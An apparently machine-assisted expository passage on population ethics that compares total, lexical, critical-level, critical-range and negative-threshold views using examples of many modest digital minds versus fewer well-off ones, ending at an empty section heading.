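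In Roller-Coaster Z, the good things are just as good as in the world of excellent lives, but so much else is bad that life is barely worth living. These lives fall below a threshold set by the amount of welfare but pass one set by the presence of the best things in life, so the qualitative reading gives no reason to prefer Few. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge that Perfectionism alone may fail to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. This case shows why, since a life can be barely good and still have everything a perfectionist values. If 10 trillion minds all made great discoveries and formed deep friendships, but also suffered almost enough to cancel them out, the best things in life would be far more plentiful than in Few.

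Parfit said that Roller-Coaster Z raised questions he would not discuss. A perfectionist could answer by requiring that a life both contain the best things and be well above the neutral level. This condition would combine the two readings and seems natural to add, but it means that the best things in life cannot by themselves explain why Few is better. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that a richer account of the quality of life, covering more than well-being and the best things, could deal with the problem.

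A fourth case separates the readings in the opposite direction. A digital mind feels intense pleasure, always of the same kind, throughout a long existence. It has no relationships, pursues no projects and understands nothing. On a hedonist account of welfare, its life could easily be at level 100.

| Future compared with Few | Quantitative reading | Qualitative reading |
|---|---|---|
| Drab Z | Few is better | Few is better |
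| Short-Lived Z | Few is better | Depends on which goods fit into a short life |
| Roller-Coaster Z | Few is better | The principle does not favour Few |
| 10 trillion minds with great but uniform pleasure | The principle does not favour Few | Few is better |

The last row shows the main problem with the qualitative reading. Few would still be the better future even if each of the 10 trillion minds had as much welfare as each mind in Few, and there were a thousand times as many of them. Someone who thinks that the goodness of a future depends only on how good it is for those who live in it will find this very hard to accept. The quantitative reading has the opposite problem, because it gives people who rejected Many for its lack of art, love and discovery no grounds to object to a future that lacked them just as completely, provided that the pleasure was strong enough.

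Parfit's remarks favour the qualitative reading. He imagined a human who never develops beyond infancy and has only a baby's pleasures, but lives for a very long time. He believed that the best adult lives would be lexically better than this life, however long it lasted. On a hedonist count, the baby's pleasures could add up to any amount, so the baby's life must lack something other than a quantity of welfare. Parfit also insisted that a world with lives at level 2 would differ from one with lives at level 200 in more than well-being per person. The lower world would have no art or science, no deep loves or friendships, no achievement such as bringing up children well, and no morally good people.

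The disagreement may be smaller for someone who isn't a hedonist. If friendship and understanding are parts of welfare, and no amount of pleasure can replace them, then the mind with uniform pleasure is not really at level 100, and both readings place it below the threshold. Beard and Kaczmarek instead argue that Parfit used "quality of life" for something broader than welfare, so that the best things in life could make a world better beyond the good they did for anyone. A hedonist could accept the qualitative reading in that form, saying that the uniform mind has an excellent life for itself but that a world full of such minds is still poor.

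### The Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle

The third principle that Beard and Kaczmarek assign to Theory X has no threshold. It grew out of the case of the two medical programmes, which Parfit took for much of his life to show that the goodness of outcomes must be impersonal. In a posthumous paper, he argued that an outcome can also be worse because it is less good for people, even if different people exist in it. On this "wide" view, giving someone a good life benefits them, even though they would not otherwise have existed to be worse off.

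According to the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. Given a fixed quantity of welfare, the principle therefore favours concentrating it in fewer lives. The principle is harder to apply when each outcome is better in one of these ways. Beard and Kaczmarek compare n people at level 100 with 2n people at level 75. The first outcome benefits each person more, but the second benefits people more in total, by 150n to 100n. Parfit didn't say how to settle such cases, and in the manuscript he suggested that there might be no precise answer.

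Few and Many conflict in the same way. Parfit thought the dual principle would often favour an outcome with a much smaller total, but he conceded that it could still be part of a view that implied the Repugnant Conclusion.

A simple formula shows how. Where everyone in a future is equally well off, let its value be the total welfare plus a trillion times the welfare level they share. Few then scores 101 trillion (1 trillion plus 100 trillion), and Many scores 22 trillion (20 trillion plus 2 trillion). But if Many grows to 100 trillion minds at level 2, it scores 202 trillion. Giving more weight to the welfare level only increases the number of minds Many needs to overtake Few, because adding minds can raise the total without limit while Few's advantage in level stays fixed. To keep Few ahead however many minds Many contains, Parfit had to add a separate claim, that no increase in the sum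 of benefits could outweigh a great loss in the quality of people's lives if the benefits went to people whose quality of life was much lower.

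## What if lives below a threshold add nothing, or make a future worse?

Parfit's lexical view gives up the assumption that a single number can represent the value of a future. Critical-level views keep that assumption and change what goes into the sum. They subtract a fixed amount c, the critical level, from the welfare of each life before adding up:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c).

A critical-level view values a future by its total welfare minus a threshold, c, for every life in it. A life above c makes the future better, a life below c makes it worse, and a life exactly at c leaves it equally good. Setting c at 0 gives the total view. If c is 5, a life at level 2 contributes −3, even though it is good for whoever lives it. Any number of such lives has a negative total, so they can never be better than a population of excellent lives.

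*Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, by the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), credits the idea of a fixed critical level to Parfit's writings of 1976, 1982 and 1984. The 1976 citation is puzzling, because that paper, *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, criticises principles proposed by Jan Narveson and Peter Singer but contains no critical level. The 1984 citation is easier to understand, since *Reasons and Persons* discusses a "Valueless Level" below which lives add nothing. In the same year, Blackorby and Donaldson turned the idea into a family of formal principles.

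Someone who wants a threshold at c can treat the lives between 0 and c in three ways. Adding them might make a future worse, as the formula implies, or leave its value unchanged. It might also make the new future incomparable with the old one, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

### Counting modest lives against a future

Parfit called the view that modest lives count against a future the Negative Critical View. Its best defence is a proof by Blackorby and colleagues that only views of this kind meet six conditions:

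- It makes no difference which person has which welfare level.
- If the same number of people exist, nobody is worse off and somebody is better off, the outcome is better.
- Tiny changes in welfare don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking of populations of the same size.
- People who exist in both outcomes with the same welfare don't affect how the outcomes compare.
- There is at least one population to which one could add a life at some level and leave the result equally good.
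- The Repugnant Conclusion is false.

The conditions also permit versions that give extra weight to gains for the worse off. The fourth condition makes c a constant, and Parfit's objection to averaging shows why that is appealing. He argued that if the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is what matters, then whether to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to that decision.

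The proof is less useful against other threshold views, because it assumes that one number can represent each person's welfare and that any two futures are comparable. Supporters of Parfit's lexical view deny at least one of these assumptions, so the proof gives them no reason to change their minds.

Blackorby and colleagues also argue that adding a life worth living doesn't always make a future better. People who never exist have no interests, so nobody misses out if such a life never begins. This is a reasonable ground for denying that the addition is an improvement, but it doesn't explain why the addition would make things worse, as the formula implies for every life with welfare between 0 and c.

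A critical level above 0 is not a reason to end modest lives, because welfare levels describe whole lives and a person who dies early still counts among those who ever lived. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, the critical level c is 2 and two people have lifetime levels of 4 and 1, so the score is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If killing the second person would reduce their lifetime level to 0, the score would fall to 0. If the second person had never existed, the score would have been 2. On this view, it would therefore have been better not to create the second person, but killing them would make the outcome worse.

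The most famous objection comes from comparing modest lives with terrible ones. Suppose c is 5. A hundred lives at level 2 score 100 × (2 − 5) = −300, while two lives at −100 score 2 × (−100 − 5) = −210, so the formula ranks the two terrible lives above the hundred lives that are worth living. Even at level 4.9, just over 2,100 lives would rank below the two terrible ones. Gustaf Arrhenius gave the name Sadistic Conclusion to the implication that, for any population of terrible lives, some population of good lives ranks as worse.

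Parfit thought the name was unfair, because people who hold the view would regret the existence of anyone whose life was full of suffering. In *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) likewise lists "sadistic" among the slurs that philosophers use in this debate. The complaint seems right, since each terrible life in the example counts 35 times as heavily against a future as each life at level 2.

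Parfit still rejected the view. In 2016 he wrote only that he could not see how it could be true, but his 1986 paper gives more of a reason. There he imagined a past century before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, when the people of the Americas had lives well worth living but were worse off than everyone else, and neither group knew that the other existed. He found it very hard to believe that it would have been better if the Americas had been empty, and asked why these people would be "such a blot on the Universe". But if their welfare was below c, the formula implies that their existence made the world worse.

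The doubtful claim in this example is that a life makes the future worse even if it is good for the person living it and bad for nobody else. If each life at level 2 does make a future slightly worse, we should expect enough of them to be worse than two terrible lives, since enough small losses can outweigh a large one.

### Counting modest lives for nothing

Parfit called the milder option the Neutral Critical View. On this view, lives between 0 and c add nothing to a future's value, but lives below 0 still make it worse. The hundred lives at level 2 then score 0, and the two at −100 score well below 0, so the Sadistic Conclusion doesn't follow.

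The Valueless Level in *Reasons and Persons* is an early version of this view. To avoid a sudden jump at the threshold, Parfit supposed that very good lives contribute their full value and somewhat less good lives contribute less than they are worth to the people living them, with the contribution falling to 0 at the Valueless Level. The formula, by contrast, subtracts c from even the best lives. At that stage of the book, Parfit thought the Valueless Level might be the least implausible way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

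The main problem is what Parfit later called the Callous Conclusion. If lives between 0 and c all count for nothing, a future in which a trillion people live at level 0.1 is no worse than one in which the same people live at 4.9. Parfit had considered a similar objection in 1984, and replied that the number of worthwhile lives is only one of the things that make a future good, and that a lower quality of life is also bad in itself. The future at 0.1 can therefore be worse than the one at 4.9, even though the lives in both count for nothing.

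The reply works for this example, but Parfit's official version of it is narrow. On that version, an outcome is in one way bad if everyone in it would be worse off than everyone in the alternative. It would not apply if only half of the trillion people fell to 0.1, and Parfit admitted that it covers few real cases. He needed a broader principle about quality of life but never found one that satisfied him.

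There is also a logical problem if "counts for nothing" means that adding the life leaves a future exactly as good as before. Suppose this is true of a life at level 1 and of a life at level 4. Then the future plus the life at 1 and the future plus the life at 4 are equally good, since each is exactly as good as the original future. But the two contain the same number of people, and in the second somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. As Blackorby and colleagues point out, there can therefore be at most one level at which an added life leaves a given population equally good.

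Another objection concerns rare suffering. Parfit imagined a long future in which, for each person whose life is not worth living, ten billion people have lives just below the Valueless Level. The fortunate people add nothing and the unfortunate ones make the future worse, so this future would be worse than one with no people. The Negative Critical View has the same implication, even without the people who suffer.

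### Lives just above the critical level

Both treatments allow a weaker Repugnant Conclusion. If c is 5, a million lives at level 100 score 95 million under the formula. A life at 5.01 scores 0.01, so more than 9.5 billion such lives would be better. On the total view, about 20 million would be enough. The critical level greatly increases the number of lives needed, but enough lives at any level above c can still outweigh a smaller number of much better lives.

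John Broome replies that the critical level, c, must be well above 0, so the lives just above it that make up the larger population would be reasonably good. Parfit agreed that this would make the conclusion significantly less repugnant. Many people who reject the original conclusion could probably accept this one.

But raising c also widens the range of good lives that count against a future or add nothing to it. Parfit noticed this trade-off in 1984. If the Valueless Level is close to 0, it seems repugnant that enough lives just above it could outweigh ten billion excellent ones. Raising the level makes it more absurd that a few terrible lives could make a future worse than nothing when billions of people live quite well.

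Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, uses the trade-off to object to every view with a single critical level. Suppose the critical level c falls between two lives that differ only slightly, one having a gumdrop's worth more pleasure and a hangnail's worth less pain. Enough of the better lives would then be better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the worse ones would be worse than any population of awful lives. If the two lives are barely worth living, it is hard to accept that the better ones could outweigh wonderful lives. If they are very good, it is hard to accept that the worse ones could be worse than awful lives. Thornley calls this Maximal Repugnance.

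A related objection involves long lives with great highs and terrible lows. One more hangnail in such a life seems to matter very little. Yet if it takes the life from just above c to just below, a threshold view implies that a single life without the hangnail is better than any number of otherwise identical lives with it.

Neither objection is a reason to prefer the total view to a positive critical level. The total view also has a critical level, at 0, and a harm as small as a hangnail can move a life from just above 0 to just below it. The Sadistic Conclusion does count in favour of the total view, because it arises only when lives that are good for the people living them make a future worse.

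### Leaving the comparison open

Critical-range views avoid a sharp boundary by using a range of critical levels instead of one. The formula gives each future a score for every value of c in the range. One future is at least as good as another if and only if it scores at least as high for every value of c, and it is better if it also scores higher for at least one. If each future scores higher than the other for some value of c, neither is better and they are not equally good.

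Thornley illustrates the rule with one person at level 5 and three people at level 2. If c is 0, the three people score 6 and the one person 5. If c is 4, the three people score −6 and the one person 1. The two populations are therefore incomparable if the critical range contains both 0 and 4. Broome takes this to mean that it is indeterminate which population is better, while Qizilbash and Rabinowicz hold that the two are on a par, a relation similar to Parfit's imprecise equality.

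The best argument for a critical range is that it fits a common attitude to creating people. Many people think that adding someone with a modest life makes a future neither better nor worse, but also that adding a person at level 4 is better than adding one at level 1. These beliefs contradict each other if "neither better nor worse" means equally good. They are consistent with a critical range from 0 to 5, because adding either life makes a future incomparable with the original, while the future with the life at level 4 scores higher than the one with the life at level 1 for every value of c.

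The effect on the Sadistic Conclusion depends on where the range begins. If it runs from 0 to 5, the hundred lives at level 2 score higher than the two at −100 when c is 0, and lower when c is 5. The view no longer ranks the terrible lives as better, but it doesn't rank them as worse either. The result is similar for the Repugnant Conclusion. Lives at level 2 are never better than a population of excellent lives, however many there are, but with enough of them the two populations are incomparable.

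Raising the bottom of the range to 3, for example, would make the excellent lives better than any number of lives at level 2. Every value of c would then be above 2, so each added life at level 2 would make a future worse. But the Sadistic Conclusion would return. With a range from 3 to 5, a population of 207 lives at level 2 scores lower than two lives at −100 for every value of c. A critical range can't both avoid the Sadistic Conclusion and put excellent lives above any number of lives barely worth living.

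### What lives in the range do to everything else

Broome noticed that lives in the critical range are "greedy": adding them can stop a large gain from making a future better, or a large loss from making it worse. Thornley starts with one person at level 20 and a range from 0 to 4. Reducing that person to 19 and adding someone at level 2 seems to make things worse, since it harms one person and adds a life that is supposed to be neutral. But the new future scores higher than the old one when c is 0 and lower when c is 4, so the two are incomparable. The same is true if the first person falls to 18 and two people are added at level 2, or falls to 17 and three are added. Even if the first person's life became extremely bad, adding enough people at level 2 would prevent the new future from being worse.

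The problem is most striking with large populations. If the range runs from 0 to 5, a million people at level 100 are better than a million people at level −100 for every value of c. Adding 67 million people at level 2, all with some happiness and no suffering, lowers the first population's score to −106 million when c is 5, while the million terrible lives score −105 million. The first population is therefore no longer better than the second, although nobody in it has a bad life and everybody in the second has a terrible one. A single critical level of 5 would have ranked the terrible lives higher, so the range improves on that verdict, but only by leaving the two populations unranked. Some defenders, including Rabinowicz, accept this greediness.

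Thornley's next objection is about lives that contain only happiness. Suppose some of these lives are at level 5.01, just above the range, and others are at 4.99, just inside it. No number of lives at 4.99 can be better than a single life at 5.01, because each life at 4.99 scores below 0 when c is 5. Yet the two kinds of life might differ by only a few seconds of happiness, and the population at 4.99 might contain vastly more happiness in total. If the range lies lower, a similar problem can arise for lives that contain only suffering. A single critical level of 5 has the same problem with happy lives, since it makes one life at 5.01 better than any number at 4.99.

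A critical range also leaves some imprecision unexplained, because it can make populations incomparable only when they differ in size. If two futures each contain n lives, the formula subtracts n × c from both, so the one with more total welfare scores higher for every value of c. Thornley thinks this is implausible even for single lives. It might be that neither a turbulent life nor a drab life of muzak and potatoes is better than the other, and adding ketchup to the drab life need not change that. To allow for this, a view must treat welfare levels themselves as imprecise.

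Thornley's own proposal supplies it by scoring the good and bad things in a life separately and allowing a range of weights. Suppose happiness can have between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, and suffering has the rest. A life with 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering scores higher than a life with 10 and 6 if happiness has 40 per cent, and lower if it has 60 per cent, so neither life is better. This proposal avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. But a life with a little happiness and no suffering has a positive score on every weighting, so, as on the total view, enough such lives would be better than any population of excellent ones.

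| Thornley's objection | Total view | One critical level above 0 | Wide range that includes 0 | Wide range wholly above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal Repugnance | Applies | Applies | Avoided | Avoided |
| Sadistic Conclusion | Avoided | Applies | Avoided | Applies |
| One hangnail outweighs any number of lives | Applies | Applies | Avoided | Avoided |
| One happy life is not worse than any number of slightly less happy ones (or the mirror case for suffering) | Avoided | Applies | Applies | Applies |
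| Greediness of neutral lives | Avoided | Avoided | Applies | Applies |
| Populations of the same size are always comparable | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |

### What could fix the critical level?

The formula works with any value of c, so a supporter needs some further reason to choose one. People's own welfare can't provide that reason, because a life slightly below a positive critical level is still good for whoever lives it. Someone can therefore know that their life is worth living without knowing whether it makes the world better. Blackorby and colleagues require c to be above 0, but their conditions don't determine how far above. They describe c as the minimally acceptable level for an added life, but this doesn't explain what makes a level acceptable. Parfit conceded that it might be hard to decide where the Valueless Level is, but thought that this might still be easier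 than accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

One could instead work backwards from judgements about populations. How good must lives be before enough of them could be better than any population of wonderful lives? How poor must they be before enough of them could be worse than any population of terrible lives? A single critical level requires the same answer to both questions. If someone answers 20 to the first and 0 to the second, no value of c fits. A critical range from 0 to 20 would fit both answers, but all lives within it would be greedy.

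Another approach ties the critical range to what is good for the people living the lives. Rabinowicz has discussed, and Gustafsson defends, the idea that a band of lives is neither good nor bad for those who live them. If the critical range is the same band, we don't need to choose a separate level, and every life that is good for the person living it makes a future better. As Thornley notes, the Repugnant Conclusion is also less troubling on this view, because the lowest good lives are much better than the highest bad ones. But the view requires giving up a single neutral level, and it does not address greediness.

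Choosing a critical level is harder still if a population includes minds very different from human ones. A lizard or a simple digital mind might be unable to reach the welfare of a reasonably good human life, even in ideal conditions. If a single critical level were set that high, each such mind would count against a future, however well its life went for a being of its kind. If the level were low enough for simple minds to count in a future's favour, a human life at that level might be barely worth living. Giving each kind of mind its own critical level would avoid this problem, but then one life could make a future better while another with the same welfare made it worse.

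## What do negative thresholds and the not-too-bad condition say?

On a critical-level view, a terrible life counts heavily against a future, but enough good lives can always make up for it. If the critical level is 5, a life at −100 scores −105, and two lives at 100 score 190 together, which more than compensates. Under a negative threshold principle, such compensation is not always possible.

The principle has a modest and a strong version. On the modest version, no number of mildly good lives makes up for enough terrible ones, though excellent lives might. On the strong version, no number of good lives does, however good they are. The modest version is easier to believe. Creating a trillion mildly contented minds elsewhere gives no relief to a mind in agony, and it is hard to see how their contentment could make the whole future good. But the same is true if the trillion minds are ecstatic,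 so anyone who accepts the modest version needs a reason not to accept the strong one.

### Four kinds of floor

"Not-too-bad condition" is a label for any requirement that lives stay above some floor before the number of lives or total welfare may decide the ranking. It is not an established term in population ethics, and at least four different conditions fit this description.

The strictest condition allows no life below the floor. If the floor is −40, a future with one life at −50 fails, no matter how many other lives it contains or how good they are.

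A looser condition allows a fixed number of lives below the floor, say a million. This tolerates some misfortune in a huge population, but whether one more terrible life breaks the limit depends on how many there have already been. Research on lives in ancient Egypt would then be relevant to decisions about the future, which was Parfit's objection to averaging. The condition also has the odd result that a planet with one terrible life passes, but a million and one such planets together fail.

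A limit on the share of lives below the floor avoids the problem with planets, because copying a population leaves its proportions unchanged. But adding enough lives above the floor can bring a failing future within the limit. Suppose the limit is one life in a million, and ten lives in a population of a million are below the floor. Adding nine million lives at level 2 brings the population within the limit without improving any of the ten terrible lives. A negative threshold rules out this compensation, so a limit on shares is not really a negative threshold.

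The remaining condition concerns the bad parts of a life rather than its overall level. A life with good things worth 150 and bad things worth 148 has a welfare level of 2, so it passes any floor set below 0. A life with good things worth 1 and bad things worth 51 has a level of −50, even though the bad things in it add up to only about a third as much. A limit of 100 units of bad things per life would exclude the first life but allow the second. People troubled by lives in which bliss barely outweighs agony need a condition like this. They also have to decide whether to limit the total suffering in a life or its intensity at the worst moment. A digital mind that exists for a single minute of agony might accumulate little total suffering and have a lifetime level only slightly below 0, so only a limit on intensity would exclude it.

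All four floors apply to single lives, but people use them to judge whole futures. If every future with a terrible life fails and all failures are treated alike, then adding a billion terrible lives to a future that already has one makes no difference. A plausible condition therefore also has to rank the futures that fail, so that fewer terrible lives are better than more.

### Why the badness of terrible lives does not diminish

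Parfit's Absurd Conclusion arises for a view that treats the numbers of good and bad lives differently. Parfit attributed this view mainly to Peter Singer, and according to Beard and Kaczmarek, Parfit also seems to have found it attractive for a time. On this view, how long humanity lasts matters more than how many people exist at once.

In Parfit's example, one life in ten billion is wretched. Suppose that good lives can add at most 1,000 units of value in each century, while each wretched life subtracts one unit. If ten billion wretched people and all their fortunate contemporaries live in the same century, its value is at most 1,000 minus ten billion. If the same people are instead spread over ten billion centuries, with one wretched life in each, and the good lives in each century are worth 900 units, then each century is worth 899 units and the whole history is worth about 9 trillion.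 The outcome changes from very bad to very good even though nobody's life has changed.

One could avoid this result by limiting the badness of wretched lives as well. But if each additional wretched life were half as bad as the one before, all the lives after the first would together be no worse than the first, so a future with ten billion wretched lives would be at most twice as bad as a future with one. Parfit thought that suffering is no less bad when many others suffer too, so his Simple View instead removes the limit on the value of good lives. Without a further principle, enough mildly good lives could make up for any number of wretched ones.

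### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies this. According to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population that consists of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living. For example, the 10 billion minds in Few have a total welfare of 1 trillion. Replacing them with 10 billion minds at −100 makes the total −1 trillion. Adding just over a trillion minds at level 2 then brings the total above that of Few. Mixed has the same structure. Since the total view counts only the balance within each life, the minds at level 2 could also suffer agony, as long as they had slightly more bliss.

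Some people who can accept the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion find this version much harder to accept. A positive critical level seems to help, because lives at level 2 then count against a future. But Budolfson and Spears argued in 2018 that such escapes achieve little, because no leading view based on welfare avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and the other views in the literature imply an extended version that is just as repugnant.

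The extended version begins with a large population that exists in either case. One option adds 10 billion lives at level 100, and the other adds 10 billion lives at −100 and makes each existing person better off by 0.01. The second option has the greater total if the existing population exceeds 200 trillion. The critical level makes no difference here, because both options add the same number of lives and the formula subtracts the same amount for each. The existing people could already have excellent lives, so the terrible lives could be added for the sake of a tiny benefit to those who least need it. Budolfson and Spears concluded that since no plausible view avoids repugnant implications, having them is no reason to reject a view.

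### Views on which only suffering counts

Their conclusion depends on which views count as plausible. If an outcome is better only when it contains less of something bad, such as suffering or frustrated desire, then good lives have no value of their own that could offset suffering. A happy life could still be valuable because it relieves other people's suffering, but the minds at level 2 would add nothing merely by being mildly happy, so no number of them could make up for a terrible life.

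Such a view still has its own extended version. If suffering adds up, reducing the suffering of more than 100 trillion people by 0.01 each outweighs adding 10 billion lives at −100. A defender can reply that this at least trades suffering for suffering, instead of creating agony so that contented people can have slightly more pleasure. That is a real difference, but 10 billion terrible lives are still a great harm to accept for relief that nobody would notice. Avoiding this result requires a threshold within suffering, so that no amount of bearable suffering is as bad as enough unbearable suffering. Adding any number of people whose suffering is only just bearable would then be an improvement if it prevented enough unbearable suffering.

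Knutsson (2024) holds that there is no positive welfare and that the best population size is zero. He recommends a theory that Clark Wolf published in 1997, which ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. Unlike a negative threshold, it gives all misery priority over happiness, not just the misery of terrible lives. If misery simply adds up, the theory implies that enough slightly miserable lives are worse than 10 billion terrible ones.

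Arrhenius has several theorems showing that no theory of population can meet a set of seemingly reasonable conditions. They don't trouble Knutsson, because most of them assume that raising some people from a good life to a better one can counterbalance another person's bad life, and he thinks a satisfactory theory should reject such trade-offs. He also accepts that an empty world is the best one. The philosopher Christoph Fehige, whom he quotes, compares a life to a barrel of water. A full barrel can lose a glass of water, but it can't be made any fuller. In the same way, a life with every desire satisfied is neutral, and one frustrated desire makes it slightly bad.

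Knutsson is right that most people finding this implausible proves little. But his own rejection of counterbalancing is the same kind of judgement, and he says his aim is not to argue for the views he favours. Someone who thinks happy lives have value therefore needs another reason to give up that belief. Avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion would be a good reason only if no less drastic view could avoid it.

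### A total view with two kinds of welfare

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) discusses a less drastic view, Lexical Total Utilitarianism. It gives each life a pair of numbers, like the pairs that made Parfit's lexical view consistent, but allows both numbers to be negative. The first number takes priority and covers what is deep and important in a life, while the second covers more trivial goods and bads.

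| Kind of life | Deep goods and bads | Trivial goods and bads |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 3 | 40 |
| Mildly good | 0 | 2 |
| Slightly bad | 0 | −2 |
| Terrible | −3 | −40 |

Ten billion terrible lives have a total of −30 billion on the first scale. Adding mildly good lives never changes that total, so a population made up of both is always worse than an excellent population. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is therefore false on this view, even though happy lives have positive value. The view thus contains a negative threshold in its modest version, though ten billion excellent lives would still make up for ten billion terrible ones.

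What belongs on the first scale matters a great deal. Mogensen's examples are autonomy and meaningfulness, which a simple mind might be unable to have or lack in any interesting sense. If agony counted only on the second scale, a simple mind in constant agony might have the pair (0, −1,000), and 501 mildly good lives would outweigh it. A supporter who wants to protect such minds has to count extreme suffering as one of the deep bads on the first scale, whatever else the mind can experience.

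The extended version also returns on the first scale. Adding 10 billion excellent lives is 60 billion units better than adding 10 billion terrible ones, but that difference would be outweighed if more than 6 trillion people each gained 0.01 units of the deep goods. This is less disturbing than accepting terrible lives in exchange for trivial pleasures, but Budolfson and Spears could fairly say that tiny changes still outweigh agony.

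### Mogensen's argument for the strong version

Lexical Total Utilitarianism allows excellent lives to make up for terrible ones. Mogensen sets out an argument for lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, on which nothing can make up for them. This view holds that there is a level of suffering so severe that adding even one life at that level makes a population worse, however many good lives accompany it and however good they are. It therefore sets the strictest kind of floor. Mogensen does not claim that anyone should accept this conclusion, and is mainly interested in what avoiding it would require.

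Three of the premises concern the structure of the ranking:

- Completeness: of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: a population that is no worse than a second one, which is itself no worse than a third, is also no worse than the third. ("No worse" here means at least as good.)
- Separability: adding the same lives to two populations does not change how they rank.

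The other two premises concern bad lives. One is that enough terrible lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives. This is contrary to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, on which a large enough population of lives almost worth living would be worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. The other is that, whatever good lives are added, adding enough slightly bad lives with them makes the result worse than adding nobody.

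The argument first shows that if ten billion terrible lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives, then even one terrible life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Suppose instead that one terrible life is not worse than, say, a trillion slightly bad ones. By completeness, the terrible life is then at least as good as the trillion. By separability, two terrible lives are at least as good as one terrible life and a trillion slightly bad ones, which are in turn at least as good as two trillion slightly bad ones. Repeating this step shows that ten billion terrible lives are at least as good as ten billion trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the starting assumption.

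For any population of good lives, however large and blissful, adding it together with enough slightly bad lives is worse than adding nobody. Replacing all those slightly bad lives with one terrible life makes things worse still. By transitivity, adding the good lives and the one terrible life is worse than adding nobody.

Some philosophers think the conclusion is plausible in its own right, because of cases like Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Mogensen doubts that the story supports it. Readers' sympathy for the citizens who leave may come from the belief that it is wrong to treat a child that way, which is a belief about how to act rather than about how good the outcome is. If the child lived in a distant country and did not suffer for the city's benefit, but helping the child would destroy the city, Mogensen would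 not have the same reaction.

The most serious problem with the conclusion is that it seems to imply that if at least one future life will fall below the threshold, it would be better if nobody else ever existed. A supporter could set the threshold so low that it is uncertain whether any life will ever be that bad. There may also be reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on which outcome is best. But many people will see the implication as a reason to reject one of the premises.

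### Which premise to reject

The argument needs completeness only for the step from many terrible lives to one. Many philosophers already believe that some populations are only roughly comparable, which gives them a reason to reject completeness. Without it, the argument still shows that some fixed number of terrible lives makes a future worse, whatever good lives accompany them. If that number were ten billion, it would be only one in a billion billion of the 10²⁸ expected future people in an estimate Mogensen cites. Adding even one terrible life, along with any number of good lives, could still never be at least as good as adding nobody.

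Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of rejecting transitivity. Rejecting separability is less extreme, but it makes the value of adding people depend on distant populations that nobody can affect.

Someone could instead accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as the total view does. Blackorby and colleagues did not see what was repugnant about it. Someone could also say that enough terrible lives are neither better nor worse than a vast number of slightly bad ones. But if the other premises apart from completeness are true, it would then not be worse for all sentient life to disappear at once, as long as the future would otherwise contain some fixed number of terrible lives, even if everyone else were blissfully happy.

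The last option is to deny that enough slightly bad lives can always outweigh good ones, as Lexical Total Utilitarianism does. An excellent life has a positive first number, which slightly bad lives do not reduce. The drawback is that enough excellent lives justify adding any number of people whose lives are not worth living. Mogensen expects many people to dislike this, but thinks the argument may make them more willing to accept it. The question also matters for animals, since there are about ten thousand trillion ants and many animals die soon after birth. If these brief lives are slightly bad, whether the world is good overall may depend on whether enough of them can outweigh the best human lives.

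### Is a positive threshold stable without a negative one?

The lexical principle Parfit defended does not cover terrible lives, so he could consistently leave open how they compare. But adding the claim that there is no negative threshold creates serious problems.

Suppose that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mildly good lives, and that for any number of terrible lives, enough mildly good lives would make up for them. Then adding a trillion terrible lives along with enough mildly good lives is at least as good as adding nobody. By separability, replacing the mildly good lives with ten billion excellent ones is an improvement. By transitivity, adding a trillion terrible lives and ten billion excellent ones is therefore better than adding nobody. The same reasoning works for any number of terrible lives, and ten billion excellent lives are always enough.

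This is Mogensen's argument with good and bad swapped. His premises give terrible lives priority over slightly bad ones but don't give excellent lives a matching priority, so no amount of happiness can make up for a terrible life. If excellent lives instead have priority over mildly good ones, and terrible lives have no matching priority, ten billion excellent lives can make up for any amount of suffering. Lexical Total Utilitarianism avoids both results by having a threshold on each side, and the total view avoids them by having none.

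Parfit could object that he never accepted completeness, and that terrible lives combined with enough mildly good ones are neither better nor worse than nobody existing. But this only weakens the result. Ten billion excellent lives would still stop any number of terrible lives from making a future worse, which is close to the Nietzschean view about suffering that he rejected. If he kept separability and transitivity, he would need a negative threshold to avoid it.

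There is some evidence that Parfit would have accepted a negative threshold. In an unpublished manuscript that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, he considers the view that the ancient Greeks should have abolished slavery even if this had prevented most of their great achievements, and that history would then have been imprecisely equally good. On his positive principle, losing such achievements should make history worse, however much ordinary welfare people gained. Beard and Kaczmarek infer that the badness of slavery must be comparable in kind to the loss of the best things in life.

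In another unpublished passage, Parfit presents a weaker idea. He compares an outcome in which Tom's lifetime welfare is −100 and Dick's is 100 with one in which neither exists. He says that most people would think the first outcome worse, and suggests that causing someone to have a bad life might be more bad than giving someone an equally good life is good. This asymmetry is not a threshold, because if Tom's life counts double, it subtracts 200 units instead of 100, and 101 mildly good lives at level 2 still outweigh it.

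## How does each view rank many modest digital minds against fewer well-off ones?

The total view ranks Many first, Mixed second and Few last. With a critical level of 5, Few ranks first, Many second and Mixed last. Each mind in Few contributes 95, so Few scores 0.95 trillion. Each mind at level 2 contributes −3, so Many scores −30 trillion. Mixed scores −30.52 trillion because each of its 10 billion terrible lives contributes −55 instead of −3. A future with no minds scores 0, so this view ranks Many below it.

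### How high the critical level has to be

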